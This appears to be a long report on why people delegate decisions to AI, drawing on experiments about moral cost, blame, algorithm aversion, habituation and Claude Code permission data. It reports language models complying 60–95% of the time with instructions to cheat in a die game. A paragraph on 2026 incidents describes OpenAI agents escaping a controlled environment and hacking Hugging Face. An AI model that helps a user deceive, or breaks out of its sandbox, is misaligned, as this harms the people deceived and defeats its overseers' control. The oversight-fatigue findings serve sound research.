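In the donation experiments, no one could gain money by delegating. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested whether AI also makes it easier to be selfish. They gave each dictator $10 to divide with a recipient. Dictators could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but around 35% chose it, and these dictators gave significantly less. The researchers added a control condition in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to distinguish the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from that of the distance it put between the two players.

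Prosocial people, who care more about what others receive, were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. They would be expected to give more without it, so a greater willingness among selfish people to use ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the lower transfers. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people had more guilt to avoid, and so more to gain from sharing responsibility. If they are right, moral discomfort led people to delegate.

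How people instruct a machine matters too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant could expect 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and told it what to do in different ways:

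| How participants reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain these figures by the moral cost to the principal, their term for the person who gives the instructions. Cheating is unpleasant because people don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. A participant who writes a rule that turns every two into a six has put the lie into her own words, while one who sets the dial to profit can tell herself that she merely wanted to do well and didn't choose how the machine did it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the study, the researchers compare setting the dial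 to telling somebody to "minimize my tax burden" and then looking the other way, instead of dictating each false entry on the form.

Suppose that lying in person feels as bad to a participant as losing 40 cents, and that setting the dial to profit feels as bad as losing 10 cents. Cheating on every roll would earn her about 25 cents more than honesty. Her values are the same either way, but she reports honestly when she does it herself, because 40 is more than 25, and cheats when she uses the dial, because 10 is less.

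Vagueness may not be the only cause, because a dial with profit at one end could suggest to participants that the researchers regard profit as an acceptable goal. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since the new dial also offered profit as a goal. Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when participants had to write explicit rules, perhaps because writing one dishonest rule feels less bad than telling ten separate lies. The researchers had not expected this drop.

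Vague instructions made cheating easier and changed what people asked the machine to do, but they had no visible effect on how many people used one. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants who could use a machine were free to report for themselves instead. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whether or not they could be. Among those who did, the honesty figures were much the same as before. In later experiments, after participants had tried the task themselves and also delegated it, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

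Delegating to a machine instead of a person made little difference to what people requested. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game, and there was no clear difference between instructions for a person and for a language model. In another experiment, participants had to report earnings that would be taxed to benefit the Red Cross. On average, they told human agents to declare 85% of the money and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant gap.

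When asked to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rates for current models may differ. Explicitly forbidding the specific lie reduced the models' compliance most. A human deputy may refuse, on grounds of conscience, a dishonest instruction that the decision-maker was willing to give. Whether a machine refuses depends on how its developers or operators have set it up.

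### What others think of the person who delegates

Until now, $m$ has covered both a decision-maker's own discomfort and her fear of what others will say. These can point in opposite directions, so it helps to separate them. If $r$ is the reputational cost, meaning what she expects to lose because others think worse of her for delegating, she delegates when

$$G > m + r$$

Here $G$ is still the net gain from using the agent, and $m$ is now only the discomfort she would feel if nobody ever found out. Either cost can be negative.

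Suppose the manager with 300 applications dreads turning people down and would pay $300 for the relief of handing the task over, so $m$ is −$300. She also expects her director to think she is shirking, which she would pay $500 to avoid. The net cost is $200, so she will use the agent only if it otherwise gains her more than that. If the director could never find out, she would use the agent even if it otherwise lost her up to $300.

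Participants in the donation and die experiments had little reason to worry about their reputations, since their main audience was the researchers. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about $m$ than about $r$. To measure $r$, researchers need someone who watches the participants and judges them.

*Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) examined the delegation of tasks that affected another person's pay. People hesitated to delegate these tasks to a machine, and impartial observers were critical of those who did. Neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor a lack of trust explained this, and Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people dislike the use of machines in moral matters as such.

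Four years later, the same two researchers and a colleague published a result that points the other way. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl 2022), participants solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. The delegate was either a fellow participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set an amount for each possible case before learning what had happened.

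When the outcome was good, affected people rewarded decision-makers about equally whether they had delegated or not. When it was bad, decision-makers who had delegated to the algorithm avoided a "punishment" that was mostly a smaller reward. They received €1.30 on average, while those who had relied on their own answers received €0.85. Delegating to another person brought no such benefit, with averages of €0.83 with delegation and €0.73 without it.

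This is weak evidence that machines attract less blame than people. Feier and colleagues' 2021 preprint, which reports these figures for 149 participants, compares delegating with not delegating separately for each type of delegate. The 44-cent gain for algorithms was statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the 10-cent gain for people was not, but this doesn't establish that the two gains differ. Participants did not seem to expect lenient treatment either. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

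The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Gogoll and Uhl's judges were impartial observers, whereas Feier and colleagues asked the people who would receive the bonus. The earlier study used a mathematical task. The later one used visual pattern puzzles, because people tend to doubt that a machine could fail at arithmetic. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation is a guess.

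Studies differ on whether people blame AI less than humans. Hüholt and Szech cite two in which people blamed AI less than humans for the same moral violation. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found no general difference, though people oddly blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. Either way, how much people blame a machine may not determine how much they blame its user. Feier and colleagues cite research in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked alone. They also cite the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who warns that the human in charge can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for accidents she could not have prevented.

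Officials may be less forgiving than participants in an experiment. Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply in 2017 after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". The people affected in the experiment had only a few euros at stake and no reason to suspect that the decision-maker had set up the algorithm to her own advantage.

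The conflict between decision-makers and affected people is clearer in layoffs. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff decision. Participants who decided on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate it to AI than those who acted for someone else. In interviews, the main motive for delegating was relief from the burden of responsibility. Affected people preferred that a human decide when the decision-maker was acting on her own behalf. People who act for others may be more cautious because they have to answer to those people and could damage their own reputation, but the difference could also come from a stronger sense of duty.

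### Hiding the use of AI from an evaluator

In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred images into 16 categories. Workers first chose a category and then saw an AI's recommendation, which they could accept or reject. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score each worker, and the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

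Workers switched on 30.5% of images when their use of AI was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They gave up accuracy to look less dependent on the AI, even though they all knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be if they did the same task again with AI help.

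This is strong evidence that concern about their reputation made workers less willing to use the AI, because the groups differed only in what the evaluator could see. The evidence concerns advice, not full delegation, since workers made the final decision on every image. Concern about reputation also explains only part of their reluctance. Even in private, workers kept their own answer in 36% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and visibility to the evaluator raised this by eight percentage points.

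Almog's model of the decision has a simple form. Let $p$ be the worker's confidence that her own answer is right, $\kappa$ the AI's accuracy, and $\lambda$ the penalty she expects for relying on it, measured in accuracy. She switches to the AI's answer if

$$p < \kappa - \lambda$$

With no penalty, she should switch whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own answer. To estimate the penalty, Almog asked returning workers to act as evaluators and score other workers, with a bonus for picking accurate ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected to be scored this way would set $\lambda$ at 0.36 and switch only if she was less than 49% sure.

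The penalty may reflect a judgement about skill rather than moral disapproval. If two workers both got 80% of the images right, the one who used less AI help is probably better at the task, and an evaluator could reasonably expect more of her. Workers also seemed to worry about what AI use implied about their judgement. Almog let them choose a trait to feature in their public feedback on Upwork. When the feedback would also disclose whether they had used more AI than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% otherwise.

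Some workers were told, as reassurance, that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others whose use was visible. Several said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

These results are compatible with the lenient treatment that Feier and colleagues found, because the judges were deciding different things. The people in the puzzle experiment were reacting to a loss, and a machine's error may have seemed less like the decision-maker's fault. The evaluators on Upwork were choosing whom to hire, so they cared about what a worker could do without help. If a manager uses an agent to reject applicants, the applicants might blame her less for a bad decision, while her director might question whether her work justifies her salary.

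## How experience with results changes willingness to delegate

A manager who has never used a hiring agent has to guess how good it is. After a year of using it, she may learn from the results, meaning that she revises her estimate of $V_A$, the value of the agent's decisions, based on how those decisions turned out.

A standard formula tells her how far to adjust it. Suppose she believes that a share $\mu_0$ of the agent's hires will do well, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already watched $w$ hires. She then sees $n$ real hires, of whom a share $s$ do well. Her new belief should be

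$$\mu_1 = \frac{w\mu_0 + ns}{w + n}$$

If she starts at 60% with a firmness of 10 hires, and 16 of the next 20 hires do well, her new belief is (6 + 16)/30, or about 73%. A manager with a firmness of 100 would move only to 63%. The formula assumes that she gives every result the same weight whoever produced it, and that the results she sees are a fair sample. People often violate one of these assumptions.

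### Losing confidence after mistakes

In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to bet on a statistical model or on a person. In the first study, participants played MBA admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done. Both they and the model used the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Before betting, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how far off they were, some did both, and some did neither. Each participant chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

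The model forecast more accurately than the participants. In the practice round, it missed a student's true rank by 23 percentiles on average, while participants missed by 27. When ranking American states by airline passengers, its errors were about half the size of theirs. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people bet on it less often than participants who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

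In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66, so they were no longer more confident in the model. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and its average miss of 23 percentiles may have disappointed people. But participants' own misses were larger and barely lowered their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves still bet on the human.

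Later work has made this look less like a general rule. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people can start out giving more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested the separate question of whether people then punish the algorithm's mistakes more harshly. They showed 900 people identical track records, each listing eight successes and failures. They told some participants that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, others that they came from human forecasters, and others that they came from dice rolls. After each record, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

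Participants were more willing to count on a success after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was significant in a regression that used every decision, but not in a simple comparison. In the regression, a record of mostly failures lowered confidence in humans slightly more than confidence in AI, the reverse of the 2015 pattern.

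Herold and colleagues also told participants how well their own guesses had gone and let them choose an AI or a human forecaster for one last round. Of those who had been judging an AI, 65% stayed with it after doing well and 47% after doing badly. Of those who had been judging humans, 25% stayed after doing well and 12% after doing badly. The difference between good and bad feedback was similar in both groups. The feedback was about participants' own guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy, so this is a weaker test of how people react to a machine's errors. The task also involved share prices, a subject on which people readily trust AI.

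### What an override does to acceptance

The 2015 results left companies with an awkward problem, since almost any useful algorithm makes visible mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried letting people change the forecasts. Participants had to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test and learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use their own forecasts or the model's, with different rules about changing the latter:

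| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, study 1 (288 people) | Chose the model, study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

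Changing a forecast by two percentiles does little when the forecast is typically wrong by 17.5. In the second study, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of error, so the right to make such a change was worth about four cents at most. Yet having that right led roughly a fifth of the participants to use the model. They can't have wanted it mainly to correct errors. More likely, people dislike having no say, and a token say removes much of that dislike. In the rule for delegating, the dislike is part of the moral cost $m$ or something close to it.

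In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 participants made ten forecasts with a model. Half had to use the model's figures unchanged, while the rest could adjust them either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. After learning how they had done, all participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who had been able to adjust the figures were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. The model was equally imperfect for both groups, so having some control seems to make people more forgiving of mistakes.

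Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people predicting hourly bike rentals and again found that people used a model more when they could adjust it. They also showed some participants charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected each prediction, which produced a small, nonsignificant increase in use. However, only 180 participants could choose whether to use the model, so the study could detect only an increase of about 15 percentage points or more. It therefore gives stronger evidence that letting people adjust a model increases its use than that explaining the model's predictions has no effect.

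Some of the adjustments were useful. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. The earlier paper cites several studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse, and it addressed this problem by allowing only small changes.

For the manager with 300 applications, the equivalent would be a right to stop five of the agent's 280 rejections before they go out. This might make her much more comfortable using the agent, but the other 275 rejected applicants would be no better protected than under full delegation. An override of this size makes the decision-maker more willing to delegate, but the experiments contain no evidence that it would make the people affected more willing to accept delegation.

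### The selective-use trap

Too much distrust of an agent can last longer than too much trust, even when people read every result correctly. People who trust a bad agent keep using it and eventually see its failures, while people who distrust a good one stop using it and get no further evidence.

Partial use can be worse than no use, because it produces misleading results. Suppose a saleswoman has 100 prospective customers, 50 of them strong and 50 weak. Strong ones buy 30% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, and a new tool handles both exactly as well as she does. Because she doesn't trust it, she tries it only on 20 weak customers:

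| How she handles the customers | Strong | Weak | Sales | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 30 | 18 | 22.5% |
| With the tool | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The tool looks less than half as good as she is. She has no reason to risk it on a strong customer, so she never sees a result that would change her mind. More data wouldn't help, since with 1,000 customers she would see the same two percentages and be more confident in them. If she compared only the weak customers, she would see 10% in both cases, but she would first have to doubt her original comparison.

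Compulsory use removes the problem. If her employer makes her use the tool for all 100 customers, 20 of them buy, the same number as before the tool arrived. She now has a fair comparison, even if she doesn't understand what was wrong with her earlier comparison.

### Three weeks of compulsory use

Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, found a trap of this kind at a large online education company in China. Its sales workers booked trial lessons for prospective students. A worker could pick the teacher from a list or fully delegate this small decision by clicking a button that let an algorithm choose and book the teacher. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, workers used the algorithm for about 20% of prospective students, mostly those least likely to buy.

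For three weeks in 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 59 of 171 workers to book only through the algorithm and 53 to book only by hand, while the other 59 could choose as before. Afterward, everyone could choose again.

In the following month, workers who had been forced to use the algorithm used it 15.8 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, which raised their use from 21% of bookings to somewhat more than a third. They also used it more for strong leads. Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, writes in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* that the increase did not fade during that month.

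The algorithm did about as well as the workers. During the three weeks, leads booked by the algorithm group bought courses about as often as those booked by the free-choice group, with an estimated difference of 0.3 percentage points and a standard error of 0.5. Its advantage was that workers no longer had to search for a teacher. Yet even after three weeks of experience, workers booked almost two-thirds of their leads by hand. Some may have had information about a family that the algorithm lacked, and others may have preferred to choose for themselves.

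Workers might have continued out of habit, and Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *Appendices for "How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption"*, set out a model for telling habit from learning. Let $a$ be the share of leads that a worker gives to the algorithm, $a_0$ the share she gave it in the previous period, and $v$ how well she believes it performs. She chooses $a$ to maximise

$$E[R(a, v)] - C(a) - H(|a - a_0|)$$

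where $R$ is her expected reward from serving a lead, $C$ is the effort it takes, and $H$ is a habit cost that grows as she moves away from what she did before. Compulsory use sets $a_0$ to 100% for everyone in the group. Habit therefore pulls all of them the same way, whatever happened to their sales. Learning predicts a difference between workers, because those whose results improved most should raise their opinion of the algorithm most and use it most afterwards.

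The data fit the learning prediction. In the group that had to use the algorithm, workers whose sales success rose more during the three weeks used it more later. The free-choice group showed no such link. Workers had not been learning from results before the experiment either. A worker's use on one day closely followed her use the day before, but did not respond to how well the algorithm's earlier bookings had sold.

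The share of leads who bought rose by 1.6 percentage points for the average worker in both groups, and the change varied between workers nearly as much in one group as in the other. Most of the differences between workers were therefore probably due to luck or to improvements unrelated to the algorithm. This makes the test of learning more convincing, since luck is unlikely to depend on how a worker already felt about algorithms. But it also suggests that workers credited the algorithm for their own good weeks. Some of those who had bad weeks may have rejected a good tool, which would help explain why individual changes in use ranged from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 85.

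The test doesn't establish how much of the 15.8 points came from learning. In one version, limited to bookings made through the algorithm, each extra point of sales success was associated with about 1.2 points more use, but the link was significant only at the 10% level. At that rate, an improvement of 1.6 points would account for about two points of extra use. The main version found a stronger link. Much of the rest may come from workers who had expected the algorithm to reduce their sales and found that it didn't, which wouldn't show up as a rise in sales. Saved effort and habit could also each explain part of the rest.

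Firms should be careful about copying the experiment. Cao warns that compulsion without a clear explanation can increase resistance. Compulsion also works only if the tool is good, since staff forced to use a bad agent for three weeks will rightly learn to avoid it. Managers who decide whether to delegate also often have nobody above them who would make them use an agent.

### Discounts and drivers

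Companies can pay customers to try AI. *From Aversion to Adoption* (Compass Lexecon, 2026) summarises a field experiment by Anindya Ghose and co-authors on 26,276 users of a large e-commerce platform who had never had a parcel delivered by a self-driving vehicle. The researchers randomly assigned users to receive one discount, a series of discounts, or none.

A single discount led people to try the delivery vehicles but had no lasting effect, and some customers used it for deliveries they would otherwise have bought at full price. A series of discounts raised adoption more than five times as much, and customers kept paying full price after it ended. Discounts worked best when they came 11 days apart on average and cut the price by about half.

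This is roughly what the learning formula predicts. Suppose a customer believes, with a firmness of 10, that a delivery will go well 60% of the time. One good delivery raises that belief to 64% and four raise it to 71%, which may be enough to make the full price worth paying. Habit formed through repetition could produce the same pattern, and the experiment did not separate it from learning. Failed deliveries undermined both kinds of promotion, which favours learning, because a habit should be less sensitive to a single late parcel. However, customers in areas with more failures may have differed in other ways.

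People also compare an algorithm's recommendations with what they already know. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers on a large Asian platform whose AI suggests where to go between rides. Drivers were less likely to follow a suggestion that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, and when unsure they tended to copy other drivers. Good outcomes from following the AI made them more likely to follow it and less likely to copy other drivers.

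Some of these drivers may have been right to refuse. The platform designed the suggestions to make the whole system efficient, which can mean sending a driver to a quiet district so that somebody is there when a passenger calls. A driver who has waited in that district before knows what he loses by going there. When an agent serves someone else's goals, experience can give people good reason to delegate less. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants also delegated less as they gained experience.

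### Rare failures and the incidents of 2026

Everyday results reveal an agent's average quality better than its risk of rare disasters. By a common rule of thumb, after $n$ decisions without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. If the manager's agent handles 300 applications without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. She learns about disasters mainly from other people's experience, and news of one can rightly lower her trust in an agent that has never failed her.

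In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) describes companies restricting what agents can do, which systems they can reach and when a person has to step in. But the article cites a survey of 500 large firms that Infosys and HfS Research conducted earlier in the year. Almost 60% of those firms already confined even their most advanced agents to simple, rule-based tasks. Because the survey predates the incident, it doesn't measure whether firms became more cautious afterward.

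Two surveys of readers and panel members by the technology news site VentureBeat come closer to showing change over time. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents from firms using autonomous agents said their firms let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% did. Among respondents with the final say over buying AI, the share fell from 88% to 61%, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain all of the drop. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

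The timing fits a reaction to the breach, but the evidence is thin. The two surveys questioned different, self-selected people, and only 140 answered in August. The August figure also includes plans, since 32% of firms with agents already allowed unreviewed changes and another 24% were building towards them. Respondents also had their own reasons for caution. Of those whose firms test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause.

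By November, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers in another survey said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Without an earlier figure from the same survey, we can't tell whether this is a rise or a fall. No published data appear to show that the incidents reduced the use of agents. The VentureBeat figures are consistent with firms keeping their agents but giving them less freedom.

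### Tasks with little moral weight

Most of the tasks in these studies had little moral significance. People forecast test scores and bike rentals, booked teachers for trial lessons, received parcels and chose where to wait for passengers. Even the MBA forecasts concerned past students, so they didn't affect anyone's admission. The studies are good evidence that doubts about performance shrink when people see fair results, but they offer little evidence about objections on principle.

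Good results increase the net gain $G$ in the rule for delegating, but there is no reason for them to change the moral cost $m$. A manager with a moral cost of $5,000 can come to agree that the agent is excellent and would gain her $1,000 but still refuse to use it.

The sales workers seem to have had few objections on principle to using the algorithm. Of the 59 who had to use it, 48 were still at the company after the three weeks, compared with 47 of the 59 who could choose. If many of them had thought it wrong to let a machine pick a teacher, more would probably have left. A firm might lose many of its therapists if it made them hand their patients over to an agent for three weeks.

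There is some evidence that moral objections outlast ordinary exposure to AI. In Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' study, people who had moralized AI more still used it less up to 573 days later. Many of them must have seen AI do something well by then, though the researchers did not control what participants saw.

Decisions with more moral weight also tend to give poorer feedback. The manager can see how the 20 people she hired perform, but she never finds out how the 280 rejected applicants would have done. If the agent wrongly turns away everyone with an unusual career, she will see no errors in its record. Each rejected applicant has seen only one of the agent's decisions, their own rejection.

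## Whether reluctance wears off with habit

Repetition might reduce a manager's reluctance to delegate decisions to an AI agent even when she objects on principle and good results do little to change her mind. She may lie awake the first time an agent turns down 280 people in her name, yet not think about it at all the tenth time, although she has learned nothing new about the agent. If such habituation is common, objections on principle could weaken without anyone having answered them.

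### A simple model of habit

Let $m_0$ be the manager's moral cost before she has ever delegated to an agent, and let $S_t$ be her stock of past use at the start of month $t$. Her moral cost in that month is

$$m_t = m_0 - bS_t$$

where $b$ is the relief that each unit of the stock brings. The stock itself follows

$$S_{t+1} = (1 - d)S_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if she delegates in month $t$ and 0 if she doesn't, and $d$ is the share of the stock that fades each month. Suppose $m_0$ is $500, $b$ is $50 and $d$ is 20%:

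| Point in time | Stock of past use | Moral cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | 0 | $500 |
| After one month of use | 1.00 | $450 |
| After three months of use | 2.44 | $378 |
| After years of use | 5.00 | $250 |
| Four months after she then stops | 2.05 | $398 |
| Five months after she then stops | 1.64 | $418 |

With steady use the stock approaches $1/d$, which is 5 here, so habit alone can't bring her moral cost below $250.

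The model predicts that reluctance falls only in people who start using the agent. If the manager would gain $400 a month from the agent but her moral cost is $500, she refuses it. Because she never uses it, her moral cost doesn't fall, and in ten years she will still refuse. If her employer makes her use it for three months, her moral cost drops to $378 and she continues by choice. If the gain were only $200, she would stop as soon as her employer let her. People who distrust a good agent get stuck in a similar way, but a colleague's good results could correct their beliefs, whereas only the manager's own use lowers her moral cost.

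Reluctance also partly returns after a break. A manager who has used the agent for years and then spends four months in another post would start using it again, because $398 is less than $400, but after five months she would not. Her knowledge of the agent's quality should fade more slowly, if at all, so a break is one way to tell habit from learning. Cao and colleagues instead checked whether each sales worker's later use tracked her own results.

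In this model, habit cannot wear down an unlimited moral cost, because subtracting a few hundred dollars leaves it unlimited. Repetition could also strengthen an objection, as when a manager grows more ashamed with every batch of rejections, and $b$ would then be negative. The stock applies only to the person who delegates, since an applicant who receives one rejection has no repeated experience to get used to.

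### Automatic approval in a coding agent

The best record of what people do as they gain experience with an agent comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which reads and edits files and runs commands for the user. During the months that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could instead let it approve everything automatically and keep only the ability to interrupt.

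People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped caring, interruptions should have fallen. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The news site The Decoder points out in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users leave the agent alone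 in more than 90% of turns.

### Trust, tiredness, better models and selection

Anthropic attributes the gradual rise in automatic approval mainly to growing trust, and partly to users changing a default setting that never suited them. If the trust comes from seeing the agent do good work, users are learning, which raises $V_A$, the value of the agent's decisions. Approving hundreds of small steps takes time, so automatic approval also lowers $C_A$, the cost of using the agent. Neither the rise in $V_A$ nor the fall in $C_A$ involves the moral cost.

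Selection could explain much of the curve, because the heaviest users may have been readier than others to give the agent freedom from the start. The curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. A fairer test would measure how often the users who eventually reached 750 sessions approved everything automatically in their first 50.

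Later figures also suggest that people who struggle may drop out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, apparent novices at the task gave up without having written any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Giving up on a session probably leads quite often to giving up on the product.

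The agent was also improving. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and success rates rose, so a person who gave the agent more freedom in April was giving it to a better agent. Better models don't seem to be the whole explanation, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when Anthropic released new models.

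The evidence for tiredness comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

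The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong click would have done them little harm, and they may take more care with their own work. That could explain why so few refused, but it doesn't explain the decline within a session well. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached the most requests, some of the decline reflects their larger share of the later requests. The rest is probably due to repetition.

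This is the closest the coding evidence comes to showing habituation, since harmless requests taught the testers little about the agent. But their attention wore off, which is different from moral reluctance wearing off, because a tester who approves the sixtieth request without reading it hasn't concluded that the machine ought to decide.

Whether reluctance wears off matters for any decision-maker who relies on an override. Suppose the hiring manager must click to confirm each of the agent's 280 rejections. By the second hundred she may be confirming them by reflex. She would then have delegated the decisions fully, even though her firm's records showed a human decision each time. She might pay more attention to a single page explaining how the agent will choose. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

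Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells the agent and published the August figures to justify making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. In the test with paid testers, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. In February the company had also argued against rules that would require a person to approve every action. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying sessions. Later figures will be harder to interpret because, since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. A further rise in automatic approval may only show that people keep the default setting.

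The larger difficulty is that writing software rarely involves a moral choice. Users most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and none of the common reasons on Anthropic's list concerned right and wrong. Software is also easy to test and usually easy to repair. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Sending a rejection letter would also be irreversible. These users probably had almost no moral reluctance to begin with, so their behaviour can't show how quickly strong reluctance fades.

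### Repugnance that lasts and repugnance that fades

AI agents are too new to have a long record, but economists have studied how moral objections to other transactions rise and fall. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) examines deals that some people want to make and others want to stop. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from serving horsemeat. They did so because they found it repugnant for anyone to eat a horse, not to protect diners' health.

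Roth compares repugnance to a technological barrier. A market can be easy to imagine yet out of reach for decades, and nobody can predict how long the barrier will last. Economists who explain the gains from a repugnant trade often find that opponents don't care about the gains. Friis and Riley found something similar with clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

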